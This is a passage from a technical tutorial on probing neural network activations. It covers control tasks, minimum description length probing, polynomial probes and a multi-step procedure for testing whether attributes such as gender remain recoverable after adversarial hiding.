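All four probes did equally well on the real task, but the large nonlinear ones could memorise nearly as well as they could predict parts of speech. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

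*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control task is unlike real language because the best model for it is a pure memoriser. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it one category. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new probe reached 74.5% on a control task and so appeared to be the least selective, but a different test suggested it was the most selective. A control therefore tests for a specific shortcut and does not measure a probe's quality in general.

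When we test whether an attribute is hidden, the control has to match the shortcut we suspect. For example, if the same authors appear in the training and test data, we can give each author a random gender. A probe that predicts these random labels on new texts must be recognising authors.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that suits correlated attributes. Its probes predict whether inserting a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the control probes' by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another. The equivalent for gender and sentiment is to shuffle the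 gender labels among texts with the same sentiment. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only what sentiment reveals about gender.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring how much effort the probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits needed to send the labels. In the simplest version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far and use it to compress the next block. Sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gave it.

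Sending 1,000 balanced yes/no labels without the activations takes 1,000 bits. Suppose a probe on one set of activations gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 after seeing 100 examples. The first 100 labels take 1 bit each and the other 900 take 0.152 bits each, for a total of about 237 bits. If a probe on a second set needs 500 examples to reach the same level, the total is about 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the attribute is easier to learn from the first set of activations.

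On ELMo's first layer, a probe was 97.5% accurate for parts of speech and 91.9% for the control task, but the description lengths were much further apart, at 96,000 and 515,000 bits. On the layer below, the probe was more accurate for the control task than for parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%), but the control labels still took more bits to describe (302,000 against 173,000). Description length also varied less with the probe's settings than accuracy did. A second version of the method, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe itself, led to the same conclusions.

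Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that, compared with training only for the main task, adversarial training increased the description length by 65% for race and 17% for gender in tweets. In biographies the length for gender rose by only 0.1%, although the probe's F1 score fell from 62.3 to 57.1. Training BERT to predict occupations had already increased the length from 27.6 to 448.9, so by this measure almost all the hiding came from ordinary training. Even when the description is long, an attacker with plenty of labelled data or a better kind of probe may still recover the attribute.

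### Which nonlinear probes to use

Researchers often choose the size and type of a nonlinear probe by habit. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) derive a choice from a symmetry of the network. If we rotate, stretch or shift the activations at the last hidden layer, we can adjust the output weights so that the outputs stay the same. The result of a probe test should therefore not depend on such changes. They prove that, among families of probes built from weighted sums of a fixed, finite set of functions, only polynomials up to a chosen degree meet this requirement. Linear probes have degree 1, and quadratic probes have degree 2.

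The proof concerns the last hidden layer, but the head after an earlier layer usually also starts by taking weighted sums, so polynomials are a sensible choice there too. The difficulty is their size. For a layer of 64 numbers, a full polynomial probe has 65 coefficients at degree 1, 2,145 at degree 2 and 47,905 at degree 3. Lee and Kondor therefore use a smaller quadratic probe, which adds the product of two weighted sums to a linear probe:

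(v₁·x + b₁)(v₂·x + b₂) + w·x + b

This probe's AUROC was 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points higher than a linear probe's on a task that required comparing different parts of a text, across several sizes of language model. One such product is also enough to find most of the hidden "country" feature in BlueDot's network, but the locker network requires four.

Low-degree polynomials still miss some codes, such as a product of three features, so the next step is to use neural networks with progressively larger hidden layers. Trying more than one type of probe also helps, since one nonlinear probe can miss what another finds, as in the INLP experiment on word embeddings.

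### A test procedure

A sound test combines several checks, because each detects a different failure:

| Step | Failure it can catch |
|---|---|
| Train fresh linear probes on the frozen encoder | The adversary lagged behind the encoder |
| Report accuracy at a threshold chosen on separate data, as well as the AUROC | Differences between the groups cancel in the score |
| Train quadratic probes, then larger nonlinear ones | The attribute has moved into a nonlinear form |
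| Repeat the tests at later layers and on the output | The head can decode a form that the probes missed |
| Repeat the tests within each main-task label | The probe detects only the label, or the overall result conceals conditional leakage |
| Test on new people and new data sources | The probe or adversary learned patterns specific to its training data |
| Make causal edits | The head does not use what the probe detects |

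A sound test should also run the same probes on a network trained without any hiding. If the probes fail there too, they may be too weak, or there may have been little to hide, as with the patients' race in Liu and colleagues' hospital summaries. The test set must also be large enough. With 500 balanced examples, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 2.2 percentage points, so a result of 53% could easily be due to chance.

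A probe's success at a later layer proves that h contains the attribute only if that layer gets all its information from h. This is true of BlueDot's network but not of a language model, where information from other words can reach the later layer without passing through h.

To test within each main-task label, we train and test one set of probes on positive texts and another on negative texts. If a probe predicts gender across all texts but no probe predicts it within either group, sentiment probably explains the overall result. If a probe does predict gender within either group, h contains information about gender beyond what the sentiment label provides.

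To test on new people, we have to put all of an author's texts in either the training data or the test data, not both. Testing on new sources shows whether the pattern exists outside the original dataset. If a probe fails on a new source, we should also train a new probe on labelled examples from that source, since an attacker might have some. Otherwise we can't tell whether the attribute is absent there or just takes a different form.

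Causal edits matter most for testing whether the head uses the attribute. The direction to edit should not come from a single probe, because that direction may include features of the main task. Swapping part of the activation between real examples and checking the other outputs makes this error easier to notice. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing removal methods on a network that does not use the attribute, to see whether its answers change. The same check works for edits.
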